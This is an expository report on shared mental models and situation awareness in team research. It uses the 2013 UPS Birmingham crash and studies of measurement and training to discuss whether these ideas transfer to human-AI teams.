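# Shared Mental Models and Situation Awareness: From Human Crews to Human-AI Teams

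## Mental models, situation awareness and the question of transfer

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another, use shared mental models and situation awareness to explain why some teams coordinate well and others badly. A mental model is the organised long-term knowledge a person uses to describe, explain and predict how something behaves. A shared mental model is the overlap or compatibility of such knowledge among team members. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the present situation, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Both ideas developed largely through research on pilots and military crews. From the 1980s researchers applied situation awareness to people who supervise automation, and from the 2000s they applied both ideas to people who work with robots and AI.

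### Two pilots on an approach

Shortly before 5 a.m. on August 14, 2013, a UPS cargo jet crashed short of runway 18 at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The captain was flying, and the first officer was the "pilot monitoring". The person in this role is supposed to watch the aircraft's state, call out deviations from the intended path and intervene if necessary, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The following account comes from the synopsis of the National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014).

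Runway 18 had no ground equipment to guide an aircraft's descent. The captain therefore briefed a "profile approach", in which the flight management computer generates a glidepath and the autopilot follows it down to 1,200 feet above sea level. At that height the pilots must either see the runway or abandon the landing. Neither pilot noticed that an old leg of the route was still in the computer. This leg made the computed glidepath meaningless, and the autopilot never began to follow it. Without telling the first officer, the captain then switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode, in which it holds the rate of descent the pilot selects.

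The switch changed the rules of the approach as well as the autopilot setting. The captain was now in effect flying what pilots call a "dive and drive" approach, in which the aircraft had to level off at 1,200 feet and stay there until the runway came into view. The first officer noticed the new mode about seven seconds after finishing the landing checklist. The captain increased the descent to 1,500 feet a minute, and neither pilot levelled the aircraft off. The first officer called out 1,000 feet above the airport but made none of the later altitude calls. *Operational Issues*, Lawrence's presentation for the investigation, lists these as 500 feet, "approaching minimums" and "minimums".

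Each pilot came to work that night knowing how a profile approach differs from dive and drive, what vertical speed mode does, and which of them calls out which altitude. Such knowledge makes up a pilot's mental models, and it changes over months of training and flying. Situation awareness is knowledge that was only minutes or seconds old, such as which mode the autopilot was in, how high the aircraft was, and how fast it was sinking. The first officer could have recited everything in the manual about vertical speed mode and still not have known, for those seconds, that the captain had selected it. Conversely, a novice might read the mode correctly off the display and have no idea what the aircraft will do next.

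The NTSB likewise reasoned that because the captain did not communicate the change, the first officer could not have a shared understanding of the approach, and her awareness suffered. The crash illustrates shared mental models and situation awareness, but it is poor evidence for any theory built on them. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's continuing an unstable approach and failing to monitor altitude. It listed the captain's silence as one of six contributing factors, along with fatigue and incomplete weather information. The descent continued even after the first officer discovered the new mode.

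The weather reports that reached the cockpit lacked a remark about variable cloud height, and both pilots seem to have expected to see the airport just after passing 1,000 feet above the ground. Their shared expectation was wrong, and they saw the runway only about five seconds before the aircraft hit the trees. Because team members can agree and still be wrong, researchers distinguish similarity (how closely members' models match each other) from accuracy (how closely they match an expert's model or the true state of affairs). A similar distinction applies to what members believe at a given moment.

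### What counts as a mental model

Much of this literature takes its definition of a mental model from Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research that became a journal article the following year. They found that the term was widely used but rarely defined explicitly. Engineers who studied the manual control of vehicles and plants had used it for about twenty years, and one review in that field had made mental models the basis of practically everything an operator does, from estimating the state of the system and choosing a strategy to selecting an action and checking the result. Used this broadly, the term is just another word for knowledge, and Rouse and Morris warned that research on it might then establish only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks".

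Rouse and Morris based their definition on what mental models are for. They compared several fields, found three common purposes, and defined mental models as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict its future states. This definition leaves open whether a person calculates the prediction or remembers it, and whether the model resembles a picture, a list of rules or something else. Rouse and Morris conceded that it does not fully separate mental models from knowledge in general, which suggested to them that the value of the construct was "possibly marginal". They kept the construct because it at least specifies which knowledge is meant and what a person uses it for.

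Rouse and Morris also doubted that anyone could access mental models directly. One method is to infer them from behaviour, as Kessel and Wickens did in a 1982 experiment. Some participants learned a control task by steering the system by hand, and others by watching an automatic controller. Both groups then monitored the automatic controller, and those who had steered by hand did better, even though they could no longer feel the control stick. Kessel and Wickens concluded that the two kinds of training had produced different mental models. They may be right, but they observed a difference in performance, and Rouse and Morris noted that such results give only indirect insight into what a mental model looks like inside.

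Asking people about their mental models is an alternative, but their answers can be unreliable. Air traffic controllers found it hard to put their "picture" of the traffic into words. In two studies of process control, operators' explanations of what they would do (or perhaps thought they should do) differed from what they did. Engineers can also assume a model, compute the performance it would produce and adjust it until the numbers fit. A good fit does not identify the model in the operator's head, because there are endlessly many imperfect models to choose from. Every later measure of how far two people's models overlap is subject to these difficulties for each person's model.

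Mental models are easily confused with situation awareness because their functions of describing, explaining and predicting sound similar to perceiving, understanding and projecting, which make up situation awareness. A literature review, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), distinguishes the two by duration and function. A mental model stays in long-term memory regardless of what the person is doing, and the person can "run" it to see what would follow from given conditions. Situation awareness arises in a particular situation, when a person applies mental models to information from the senses and working memory. The two influence each other, and a good model helps the person know where to look and fill in what the display leaves out. The review also criticizes some studies for claiming to have found a person's mental model when they recorded only the person's current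 beliefs about the situation. Measuring one can help researchers learn about the other, but does not measure it directly.

(In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means an AI model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which is a different subject.)

### Teams, automation and agents

The usual definition of a team comes from a 1992 paper by Eduardo Salas and colleagues. As quoted in the glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts, it requires at least two people who pursue a goal they share and value, depend on and adjust to one another as they work, each have their own role, and belong to the team for a limited time. The most important of these conditions is interdependence, which means that one member can do their part properly only if another does theirs. In the Birmingham cockpit, the captain could safely look for the runway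 only while somebody was watching the altimeter. In the committee's opinion, interdependence and differing roles together distinguish a team from a group.

For automation the National Academies repeat a definition that Parasuraman and Riley gave in 1997: a machine, usually a computer, carries out a function that a human previously carried out. It follows, as Parasuraman and Riley saw, that what people regard as automation will change with time. An artificial agent is something more. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, which gathered 76 empirical articles, requires a degree of self-government and self-directed behaviour, a unique role or set of tasks, and interdependent work with human members toward a shared objective. ("Autonomy" in such titles refers to the agent. A human-AI team, in what follows, is at least one person and one artificial agent with distinct roles working interdependently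 towards a common goal.)

By these standards the autopilot at Birmingham was automation, not an agent. It held the rate of descent the captain had selected, and nothing in it was directed at landing the aircraft. Many of the best-known findings about people and machines concern equipment of this kind, so applying them to a machine that plans, negotiates or reassigns work requires further argument.

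Under the Salas definition, a machine cannot be a member of a team, because the definition refers to "people". The National Academies' chapter on teamwork cites the same 1992 paper but writes "members" instead, which allows an AI system to qualify if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently. The committee argues that membership depends on how the work fits together and does not imply likeness to humans, since people and dogs make good teams. Nor does membership imply that people give up control, because who commands whom is a separate question in any team. This seems a fair answer to the suspicion that the new wording settles the matter by fiat. It justifies the word "teammate" but does not show that any findings about human teammates apply to AI systems.

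### Two predictions that could fail

Each idea comes with a central claim, and each claim is worth stating in a form that evidence could count against.

According to the theory of shared mental models, team members who have similar and accurate models of the task and of each other can predict what their colleagues will do and need, which lets them coordinate with little talk and perform better as a team. FAA guidance states as fact that cockpit crew coordination depends on a "shared mental model of each task", which in turn depends on standard procedures. Similar models may be enough where any convention will do, such as passing on the right in a corridor, an example from *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*. Where there is a right answer, such as how an aircraft flies, the models also need to be accurate.

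The claim would be wrong if teams with closely matching, accurate models anticipated each other no better than teams without them. To test this, researchers must measure the models separately from performance, but according to the same review, many experiments on shared models do not measure the models at all.

There is also reason to doubt that better mental models produce better action, even for one person working alone. *The Cognitive Psychology*, a 1997 conference paper by Doyle, cites Broadbent's 1977 finding that people's ability to control a simple simulated transport system was uncorrelated with their knowledge of how its variables were related. It also cites Kempton's study of household thermostats, which suggested that a more accurate model can even make a desired behaviour, in this case saving energy, less likely. Neither case concerns teams.

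The Birmingham accident suggests another kind of limit. According to the NTSB, the captain switched to vertical speed after the profile failed to engage, which UPS procedures did not allow. A first officer with an accurate model of the procedures would have predicted that the captain would not make that switch. To foresee it, she would have needed an accurate model of this particular captain, or the captain would have had to tell her. Shared knowledge reduces the need to talk only when events follow what the crew already know. Accordingly, Wilson stressed shared expectation during an approach in *Flight Crew Factors*, another presentation for the investigation.

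The claim about situation awareness is simpler. People with better awareness tend to make better decisions, though a well-informed pilot can still choose badly and a poorly informed one can be lucky. The claim would be false if differences in awareness had no effect on decisions. Testing it requires a measure of awareness that does not depend on the outcome, because otherwise the reasoning is circular. If the only evidence that a crew lost awareness is that they flew into the ground, the loss of awareness cannot explain the crash.

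### Four meanings of transfer

The claim that these ideas transfer to automation or AI can mean that the concept still makes sense, the measure still works, the prediction still holds, or the remedy still helps. This report introduces this four-way distinction because an idea that transfers in one sense may not transfer in another.

The concept of a mental model applies easily to a pilot's understanding of an autopilot, since Rouse and Morris were already writing about models of equipment. A model shared by pilot and machine is harder, because the machine must then hold something comparable to the pilot's model. For the people on the team, knowledge of who does what used to be fairly stable. The National Academies argue that when tasks pass back and forth between people and AI, everyone has to keep track of this from moment to moment, so it becomes part of situation awareness. They also expect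 people to have considerable trouble keeping an accurate mental model of an AI system that learns, since its capabilities change while they are using it.

A concept can transfer from human teams to human-AI teams even when a measure of it does not. Researchers can interrupt a simulation and quiz a human operator about it whether the operator's partner is a person or a computer. If they quiz the computer, it may give the correct altitude just because an engineer connected it to the altimeter, so its answer would not show whether it comprehends the situation. The National Academies consider the objective measures of situation awareness well developed and those of shared mental models much less so. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* concluded that the lack of effective measures was holding back the idea of a model shared between people and AI.

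The National Academies list as an open question whether models of human teaming are appropriate for human-AI teams. They also advise giving AI the work that it does best or that people would rather not do, which would make it quite unlike its human teammates. People and AI systems take in different data and probably interpret them with different models, and the committee treats the resulting mismatches as a risk to manage. But more similarity may not always be better, because a machine that made the same mistakes as a pilot would be poor at catching them.

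Remedies include training, briefings, spoken callouts and displays. In the webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley, the engineer who gave situation awareness its standard definition, says that displays of what an AI system is doing and about to do support awareness, while explanations, which mostly cover what it has already done, help people build mental models. Giving explanations to an operator who needs a better display may bring no benefit, and this would not refute either theory.

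A remedy can also work when it has no mental model of its own. The Birmingham aircraft had an automated voice that could announce "minimums", the call that the first officer missed, but UPS had not activated it. The NTSB thought such alerts were generally useful, though it could not know how this crew would have responded.

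## Shared mental models in human crews, 1990 to 2000

In 1990 Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, psychologists who studied training for the US Navy, tried to explain how expert teams coordinate. According to *Cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017), they had noticed that these teams could do so without having to communicate directly. To help a colleague at the right moment, a team member needs to know what the colleague is doing and will want next. Team members who don't tell each other this must get the information some other way.

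Cannon-Bowers and Salas suggested that crew members can coordinate without talking when they share mental models. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) describes them as the first to extend the idea of a mental model from individuals to teams. A first officer who knows the approach, and knows what captains do at each point of it, can have the landing checklist ready before the captain asks. Researchers call this implicit coordination, and they expected it to matter most when a team has no time to talk.

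Quiet teamwork has other possible explanations. The members may each be following a written procedure, or they may be able to see one another's hands, and neither requires a model of anyone else. Quiet teamwork was therefore a reason to look for shared models, but not yet evidence of them.

### Four models, then two

Three years later, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse wrote a chapter specifying four mental models that a team would have to share. Lim and Klein (2006) summarize them in *Team mental models and team performance*. The equipment model covers the technology the team uses. The task model covers procedures, strategies, contingencies and working conditions. The team interaction model covers responsibilities, norms and patterns of interaction, and the team model covers teammates' knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses.

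In the Birmingham cockpit, the equipment model included what vertical speed mode does, and the task model included the fact that a dive-and-drive approach levels off at 1,200 feet. The interaction model included who calls out which altitude, and the team model included whether this captain was likely to change the plan without saying so.

Team members did not have to know identical things. Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000) point out in *Measuring Team Knowledge* that "share" can mean having something in common, like a belief, or dividing it up, like a dessert. A nurse and a surgeon need some common knowledge, but the nurse does not need everything the surgeon knows. The 1993 chapter also warned that too much overlap could lead to groupthink. The theory is harder to test as a result, because a study that finds no benefit from greater similarity may have measured knowledge that the members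 were better off dividing.

Later researchers mostly worked with two models. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) combined the equipment and task models into taskwork, and the interaction and team models into teamwork. This grouping is convenient, but a measure of teamwork can largely omit knowledge of particular teammates, the fourth model of 1993. Lim and Klein, for example, measured soldiers' teamwork models by asking how closely statements such as "Team members trust each other" and "Team members communicate openly with each other" were related. Two soldiers can answer alike and still disagree about whether their own sergeant deserves trust.

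### A construct or a metaphor

Klimoski and Mohammed (1994) asked in the subtitle of *Team Mental Model* whether the idea was a construct or a metaphor. They were wary of the enthusiasm for a group mind "in some modern guise". Psychologists use "construct" for something they cannot observe directly but can define, measure and relate to other things. A metaphor is only a way of talking, so people can say that a good crew is of one mind without predicting anything beyond what they already expect of a good crew.

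Cooke and colleagues report that Klimoski and Mohammed also held that a team's knowledge is more than the collected knowledge of its members, because some of it emerges when they interact. A measure of team knowledge therefore has to capture what members do with their knowledge together, as well as compare what each of them knows.

In 2000, Cooke and colleagues still found "minimal empirical work" behind the assumption that team knowledge is critical to performance. In *Team mental models in a team knowledge framework*, Mohammed and Dumville (2001) described the research as in its formative stages and asked for direct evidence linking team mental models to outcomes. Mohammed had changed her assessment by the time of *Metaphor no more* (Mohammed, Ferzandi and Hamilton, 2010), a review citing the many studies from the previous decade that had measured team mental models directly.

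### How researchers measure the overlap

The usual method is to analyze the task, collect ratings, and compute a numerical index from them. Lim and Klein used the same method later than the experiments of the 1990s, with 71 newly formed combat teams in the Singapore Army, and published an unusually full account of it.

They began by asking five military experts what makes this kind of team effective, and reduced the answers to 14 statements about taskwork and 14 about teamwork. Each soldier then rated how closely each pair of statements within a set was related, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). A set of 14 statements has 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, so each soldier made 182 judgments across the two sets. The procedure is indirect, so the soldiers did not have to describe their own mental models, which the air traffic controllers in Rouse and Morris's review had found very hard to do.

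A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network of linked concepts. It first treats the ratings as distances, with closely related concepts near each other, and then removes every direct link that is longer than a detour. If A is 1 unit from B, B is 3 from C, and A is 5 from C, the route through B is only 4 units long and the link from A to C disappears. The similarity of two networks is

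X / (T − X),

where X is the number of links that they have in common and T is the sum of the links in both. The result runs from 0 to 1. For a whole team, researchers usually average the scores of all its pairs.

Some researchers correlate the two people's ratings directly, without building a network. The choice may not matter much, since the two indices correlated at about .88 when Lim and Klein computed both for 74 pairs of soldiers.

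Measuring the accuracy of a mental model also requires comparing it with an expert's. Lim and Klein had three army captains complete the same ratings as the soldiers, averaged the captains' ratings, and scored each soldier against that average. The captains' taskwork models had a mean similarity of .71 and their teamwork models .59, so the experts agreed less about what makes people work well together than about the task. The recruits, ten weeks into their service, had a mean similarity of only .20 with one another on both models.

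An invented example shows the uses and limits of the two scores. A captain, a first officer, and an expert each rate the ten pairs formed by five flight tasks: briefing the approach, tuning the navigation radio, lowering the landing gear, extending the flaps, and calling out altitudes.

| Pair of tasks (all ratings invented) | Captain | First officer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing – radio | 6 | 6 | 6 |
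| Briefing – gear | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Briefing – flaps | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Briefing – callouts | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Radio – gear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Radio – flaps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Radio – callouts | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gear – flaps | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Gear – callouts | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Flaps – callouts | 5 | 3 | 1 |

For simpler arithmetic, this example counts a link wherever the rating is 5 or more, which is cruder than Pathfinder's rule. The captain then has four links, and the first officer has three of the same four, so their similarity is 3/(7 − 3) = .75. The expert also has four links, but each pilot shares only two of them (briefing with radio, and gear with flaps). The captain's accuracy is therefore 2/(8 − 2) = .33 and the first officer's is 2/(7 − 2) = .40. The raw ratings show the same pattern, with a correlation of .94 between the pilots but only .35 and .38 with the expert.

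These two agree closely, but both wrongly treat the callouts as part of the routine for getting the gear and flaps down. For the expert, the callouts depend on which approach the crew has briefed. If this captain were replaced by one whose ratings match the expert's exactly, the crew's similarity would fall from .75 to .40, while its average accuracy would rise from .37 to .70. A researcher who measured only similarity would rank the less accurate crew higher. Lim and Klein note that perfect accuracy does guarantee similarity, since members whose models all match the expert's perfectly must also match one another.

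When the set of concepts is small, similarity between two people's ratings can also arise by chance. In their own hypothetical example, also with five concepts, Cooke and colleagues obtained a similarity of .22 for a pilot and a navigator, and calculated that chance alone would produce this value with a probability of .30. Averages can also mislead, because a team of three in which two members agree and the third agrees with neither may get the same score as a team in which all three agree moderately. Cooke and colleagues cite one study in which the score of the least similar pair predicted team performance better than the other ways of combining the scores.

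Specialization is harder to handle, because members compared with a single expert network score lower for not knowing one another's jobs. Cooke and colleagues recommend comparing each member with an expert in that member's own role, and separately with experts in the other roles. Some earlier evidence supported this approach. Gualtieri and colleagues found in 1996 that people with the same role on different teams thought more alike than people on the same team. Jenkins and Rentsch found in 1995 that how well members could describe a teammate's views predicted effectiveness better than similarity did. If that result is typical, knowing how a colleague thinks may be more useful than thinking the same way.

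In concept mapping, people arrange actions in a meaningful order instead of rating how related they are. In one version, each person writes down the sequence of actions that he or she and every teammate should perform. This captures who does what and when, which relatedness ratings do not, but Lim and Klein judged it too demanding for teams of seven or eight with varied tasks. Pathfinder links show that a person associates two things, but not which causes which. With either method, researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, as *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* notes, and the questions may direct people's attention to things they had never considered.

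All this partly answers Klimoski and Mohammed, because researchers can now measure the overlap separately from performance and test whether it helps. But they are still measuring a set of individuals. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a pilot who knows of a threat at point A and a co-pilot who knows of one at point B. Adding up their knowledge gives two threats. If the co-pilot keeps quiet out of deference, the crew will act as though there were only one, and if they talk, they may infer a third at point C. Cooke later built the theory of interactive team cognition on this kind of objection.

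### Fifty-six pairs in a flight simulation

Mathieu and colleagues tested the theory with 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew a series of missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately completed matrices of paired comparisons, which the researchers used to derive a task model and a team model. They measured convergence between partners with a network algorithm from the program UCINET. UCINET's usual measure is the correlation between corresponding cells of two matrices, but Cooke and colleagues, who cited the study before it was published, describe the study's index as a comparison of how central each concept was.

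Pairs with more similar models of the task or of the team later showed better team process (coordination, cooperation and communication), and better process went with better performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list only one UCINET study of process in their analysis, and it is almost certainly this one, with 56 teams. They give its correlation between similarity and process as .17, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variance. With 56 pairs, a single correlation of this size would not be statistically significant. The figure may combine several correlations from the experiment, since Lim and Klein report that both kinds of similarity were significantly related to process.

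Mathieu and colleagues concluded that team process fully mediated the relationship between similarity and effectiveness, meaning that similarity had no further relationship with results once the analysis accounted for how well the partners worked together. This is consistent with the theory, because knowledge can affect a mission only through what the crew do. It also limits the size of the benefit. In a simple chain like this, the correlation between similarity and performance equals the correlation between similarity and process multiplied by the correlation between process and performance. If the first is .17, the product cannot exceed .17, however strongly process predicts performance. According to Lim and Klein, the direct relationship between similarity and performance was not significant in this experiment.

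The expert crews of 1990 had stood out because they did not need to talk. In the flight simulation, good communication counted towards good process, so the result does not show that similar models let people do without it. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1999) came closer to testing whether they do in *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance*. They found that effective planning increased the overlap between members' models and allowed teams to communicate efficiently when the workload was high. In this literature, efficient communication typically means offering a colleague information before he or she asks for it, so team members still talk, but the speaker has to anticipate what the colleague needs.

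### Briefings and cross-training

If similar and accurate mental models help teams, training that produces them should help too. A training experiment is also a stronger test than a comparison of teams whose models already differ, because the experimenter decides which teams receive the training.

Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, assigned 237 undergraduates to 79 three-member tank platoons in a simple simulation. They varied whether teams received leader briefings, whether they received training in how to interact, and whether the environment was familiar or new. Both the briefings and the training affected the members' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance. Mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in new environments than in routine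 ones, presumably because platoons repeating a familiar mission can rely on habit, whereas in a new one they have to work out what the others will do.

Lim and Klein add that accuracy was significantly related to performance in the tank experiment, but not in a study by Webber and colleagues from the same year.

Cross-training teaches team members about one another's jobs. In positional clarification, the lightest form, they are told about the other jobs. In positional modelling they also watch those jobs being done, and in positional rotation they do the jobs themselves. Cross-training should help a team build shared mental models, because someone who has worked at the radar operator's screen is likely to have a better idea of what the radar operator needs and when.

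Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, studied 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that rotating members through the three jobs was effective. They concluded that their results and earlier work strongly supported cross-training as a way to help teams perform well. This practical conclusion would hold even if shared mental models played no part, since people who rotate also practice all three jobs, can take over from an overloaded colleague, and may be more willing to do so.

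To link the benefit to shared models, researchers must also measure the models. Marks, Sabella and colleagues measured them in two simulation experiments, with 45 and 49 teams (*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, 2002). In both, cross-training made members' models of how the team interacts more similar, and coordination was again the mediator. The first experiment appears to be the one in Sabella's dissertation, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, which put 135 psychology students into 45 teams of three and compared clarification with modelling in more and less complex environments.

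Cross-training does not always work. In *Cross-training in virtual teams*, Pryor expected both rotation and clarification to beat training in one's own role alone, but found no effect on team performance. The training also did not significantly improve members' knowledge of one another's positions. Pryor suggested information overload or a weak manipulation as possible reasons. The result is evidence that cross-training is not dependable, at least for teams that work at a distance. It is little evidence against the theory of shared models, because the training did not produce the knowledge that was supposed to improve performance.

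### Cause and correlation

The flight simulation study did not assign pairs to have similar or different models, so the link between similarity and performance may have other causes. Partners who both understood the game quickly may have had similar models because both models were accurate, and flown better because of that accuracy. Teamwork can also produce similarity. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe shared models as both shaping and being shaped by a team's interaction. Mathieu and colleagues measured the models before the team process, which helps to establish which came first, but partners who got on well from the start could still have developed both similar models and good coordination.

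The Singapore study ruled out some of these explanations. The army had assigned soldiers to teams at random and given every team the same programme, and Lim and Klein measured the mental models three weeks before assessors rated the teams' performance in the field. But taskwork similarity and accuracy correlated at .57. Teams that agreed more about the task also tended to understand it more accurately, so it is hard to say how much of any advantage came from agreement.

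The training experiments establish more, but only about whether training changes mental models. When researchers vary a briefing and mental models change, the briefing is a plausible cause. The link between mental models and performance remains a correlation, because the briefing may have improved performance in some other way, for instance by making members more confident or telling them which targets to attack first. A cleaner experiment would give two sets of teams the same total knowledge and vary only how much of it the members had in common. This is difficult because almost anything that teaches people about their teammates' work also adds to their knowledge of the team's task.

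Most of these experiments also used students who were new to the task, while the puzzle was about experts. Cooke and colleagues warn that team knowledge probably changes especially fast in undergraduates with little or no task experience. Similarity among these students may largely reflect who has learned the rules. Long-practised crews all know the rules, so they would have to differ in something else.

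Hoeft (2006) called the link between shared mental models and implicit coordination an "oft-noted hypothesis" that still needed an empirical test. In Hoeft's dissertation study, sixty two-person teams planned routes in a military reconnaissance task. Hoeft treated the members' belief that they shared knowledge separately from how much they actually shared. This distinction is relevant to the silence that Cannon-Bowers and Salas had set out to explain, because people may stop talking when they believe a partner already knows something, whether or not the partner does.

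## Situation awareness, from the pilot to the team, 1988 to 2008

Situation awareness includes what a partner already knows at a given moment. The idea began in air combat. By one account, US Air Force fighter crews returning from Korea and Vietnam used the term for the skill that won dogfights, which was reading an opponent's move and anticipating the next one a fraction of a second early. *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* (Stanton, Salmon and Walker, 2017) lists a 1987 definition by Hamilton that was still specific to air combat: knowledge of where enemy and friendly forces are within a volume of airspace, and where they will shortly be.

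A year later Endsley replaced the forces and the airspace with "elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". An element can be a patient's pulse or the pressure in a reactor, so researchers were able to apply this definition outside aviation, too. The term "situation awareness" hardly appeared in English-language books before 1988, as Stanton, Salmon and Walker show, but it spread quickly afterwards.

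Automation gave civil aviation its own reason to take up the idea. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990) describes how crews that once had too much to do now had to oversee functions the aircraft performed. It argues that keeping track takes active attention and inference, and that this effort should be counted as part of the crew's workload. In *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, Salas, Prince and colleagues (1995) cite a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that found lack of situation awareness to be the leading causal factor. They also thought the idea was not well understood.

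### The three levels

Endsley (1995) set out the full model in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. An invented example from air traffic control illustrates the model's three levels. A controller is watching two jets fly towards each other on the same route. Jet A is at 31,000 feet, climbing at 1,000 feet a minute towards 35,000. Jet B is level at 33,000. They are 30 nautical miles apart and closing at 15 miles a minute.

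At level 1, perception, the controller has taken in these heights, positions and speeds. At level 2, comprehension, the controller understands what they mean for keeping aircraft apart, which is that A will climb through B's height. At level 3, projection, the controller foresees that A will reach 33,000 feet in two minutes, just as the two jets meet. Comprehension and projection are hard to separate here, because identifying a conflict between two aircraft already involves predicting where they will be.

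The levels help identify what went wrong. One controller might not notice that A is climbing. Another might notice, but assume that A will stop at 32,000 feet, as aircraft on this route usually do. A third might see the conflict but wrongly think there are five minutes left to deal with it. A clearer display of height would help the controller who missed the climb, but might not help the one who misjudged the time.

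With 12 aircraft on the screen, there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs that might conflict, and nobody can do the calculation for every pair. Endsley treats attention and working memory as the critical limits on awareness, because people can look at only a few things at once and hold only a few in mind. Mental models and goals help them get round both limits. A controller's mental model includes which routes cross and which types of aircraft climb slowly, so only a few pairs need checking. An experienced controller may also recognise the pattern of a climbing aircraft beneath a level one and know at once what it means. The same knowledge can mislead a controller who expects A to stop at 32,000 feet. Most flights on that route do, so the controller may not look again.

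Endsley distinguishes situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process of acquiring it. Smith and Hancock objected in 1995 that the two should be treated together, because what people know directs where they look and what they do, and their actions change the situation and so what they know. A controller who turns jet A, for example, then has a new situation to be aware of. Researchers who follow Endsley therefore measure how much an operator knows at a given moment, while those who follow Smith and Hancock also want to record how the operator finds things out. Most measures in use follow Endsley.

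### Stopping the simulation, or telephoning

Endsley also published the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2006) describe how it works in *Situation Awareness Measurement*. Researchers first interview experts, analyze the operator's goals, and use questionnaires to find out what the job requires a person to know. They turn this list into questions at all three levels. The operator then works in a simulator, which freezes at a random moment and blanks every display. A computer selects questions, the operator answers from memory, and the computer records the answers. The researchers then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

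In the invented case, a level 1 question might be how high jet A is flying. A level 2 question might be which aircraft conflict under their current clearances, and a level 3 question might be which aircraft will get too close to each other within two minutes if nobody acts.

Salmon and colleagues found that SAGAT was the most widely used and best validated of the measures they reviewed. They cite test-retest reliabilities of .98, .99, .99 and .92 for the mean scores of four fighter pilots. These figures mean that the same pilot tends to get similar scores on repeated tests, but they don't show whether the scores measure awareness, and four pilots is a very small sample. SAGAT also interrupts the task, and it requires a simulator because a real flight can't be paused.

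Asking operators to answer from memory raises a deeper difficulty. Stanton, Salmon and Walker argue that the better people understand a situation, the less their picture resembles an item-by-item copy of it. A controller who has decided that an aircraft is no threat may forget its exact height, and can read it off the screen when it matters. This controller gets the level 1 question about height wrong when the screen is blank. A single score averaged over all the questions could therefore understate what experts know.

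The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic controllers in 1998, keeps the simulation running instead of blanking the screen. The researcher telephones the controller, and the time the controller takes to pick up indicates workload. The researcher then asks a question, such as which of two aircraft is higher, and times the answer. Only correct answers count, and faster ones indicate better awareness. A controller who has forgotten the heights but knows where to look will answer a little later than one who remembers them, but much sooner than one who doesn't know where to look.

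SAGAT and SPAM can rank the same two people differently, because SAGAT tests what they remember and SPAM tests how quickly they can find the information. SPAM has a weakness too, because its questions may direct attention. Asking about jets A and B, for example, could alert the controller to the conflict. The telephone call also interrupts the work.

Self-ratings are much cheaper. The best known is Taylor's Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), from 1990, in which operators finish the task and then rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7, including how complex the situation was and how much mental capacity they had to spare. A shorter version has three ratings: the demand on attention, the supply of attention, and understanding. Researchers usually combine these as

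understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose a controller never noticed jet B. The session felt easy, so this controller rates understanding 6, demand 2 and supply 5, which gives 6 − (2 − 5) = 9. A colleague who saw the conflict and worked hard to resolve it rates them 5, 6 and 5, which gives 4. The ratings are invented, but any self-rating has this problem, because people cannot report what they do not know they missed. SART scores also partly reflect workload, and operators who give their ratings afterwards may forget their worst moments or remember the session differently because of its outcome.

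SART measures something closer to how aware people feel. This matters because a controller who feels aware of the situation has no reason to look again or ask a colleague. McGuinness's QUASA technique (2004) measures actual and perceived awareness separately by asking operators whether a statement about the situation is true or false, and then how confident they are in the answer. It can therefore show when operators are confident but wrong, which neither SAGAT nor SART can do on its own.

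Other methods infer awareness from behaviour. Expert observers have rated platoon leaders on 28 behaviours, but they cannot see what the leaders know. Eye trackers record where people look, but people sometimes look directly at something without taking it in.

### Whose awareness is it?

Friendly fire caused 35 of the 146 US casualties in the first Gulf war, according to figures that Salmon and colleagues cite. They suggest that such losses may be related to poor awareness of one's own and enemy forces. A gunner can see a tank clearly without knowing whose it is, while someone on another radio net knows. Yet all seventeen techniques for measuring awareness that they examined in detail focused on individuals. To measure a team's awareness, researchers first had to decide what it consists of, and by 2006 they had at least three answers.

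Endsley treats awareness as something individuals have. She defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. The National Academies point out that one member having a piece of information doesn't help if the member who needs it lacks it. Any such gap is a failure. At Birmingham, the crew's team awareness was deficient until the first officer noticed the new autopilot mode. Endsley and Jones define shared situation awareness as the degree to which members have the same awareness of the requirements they have in common.

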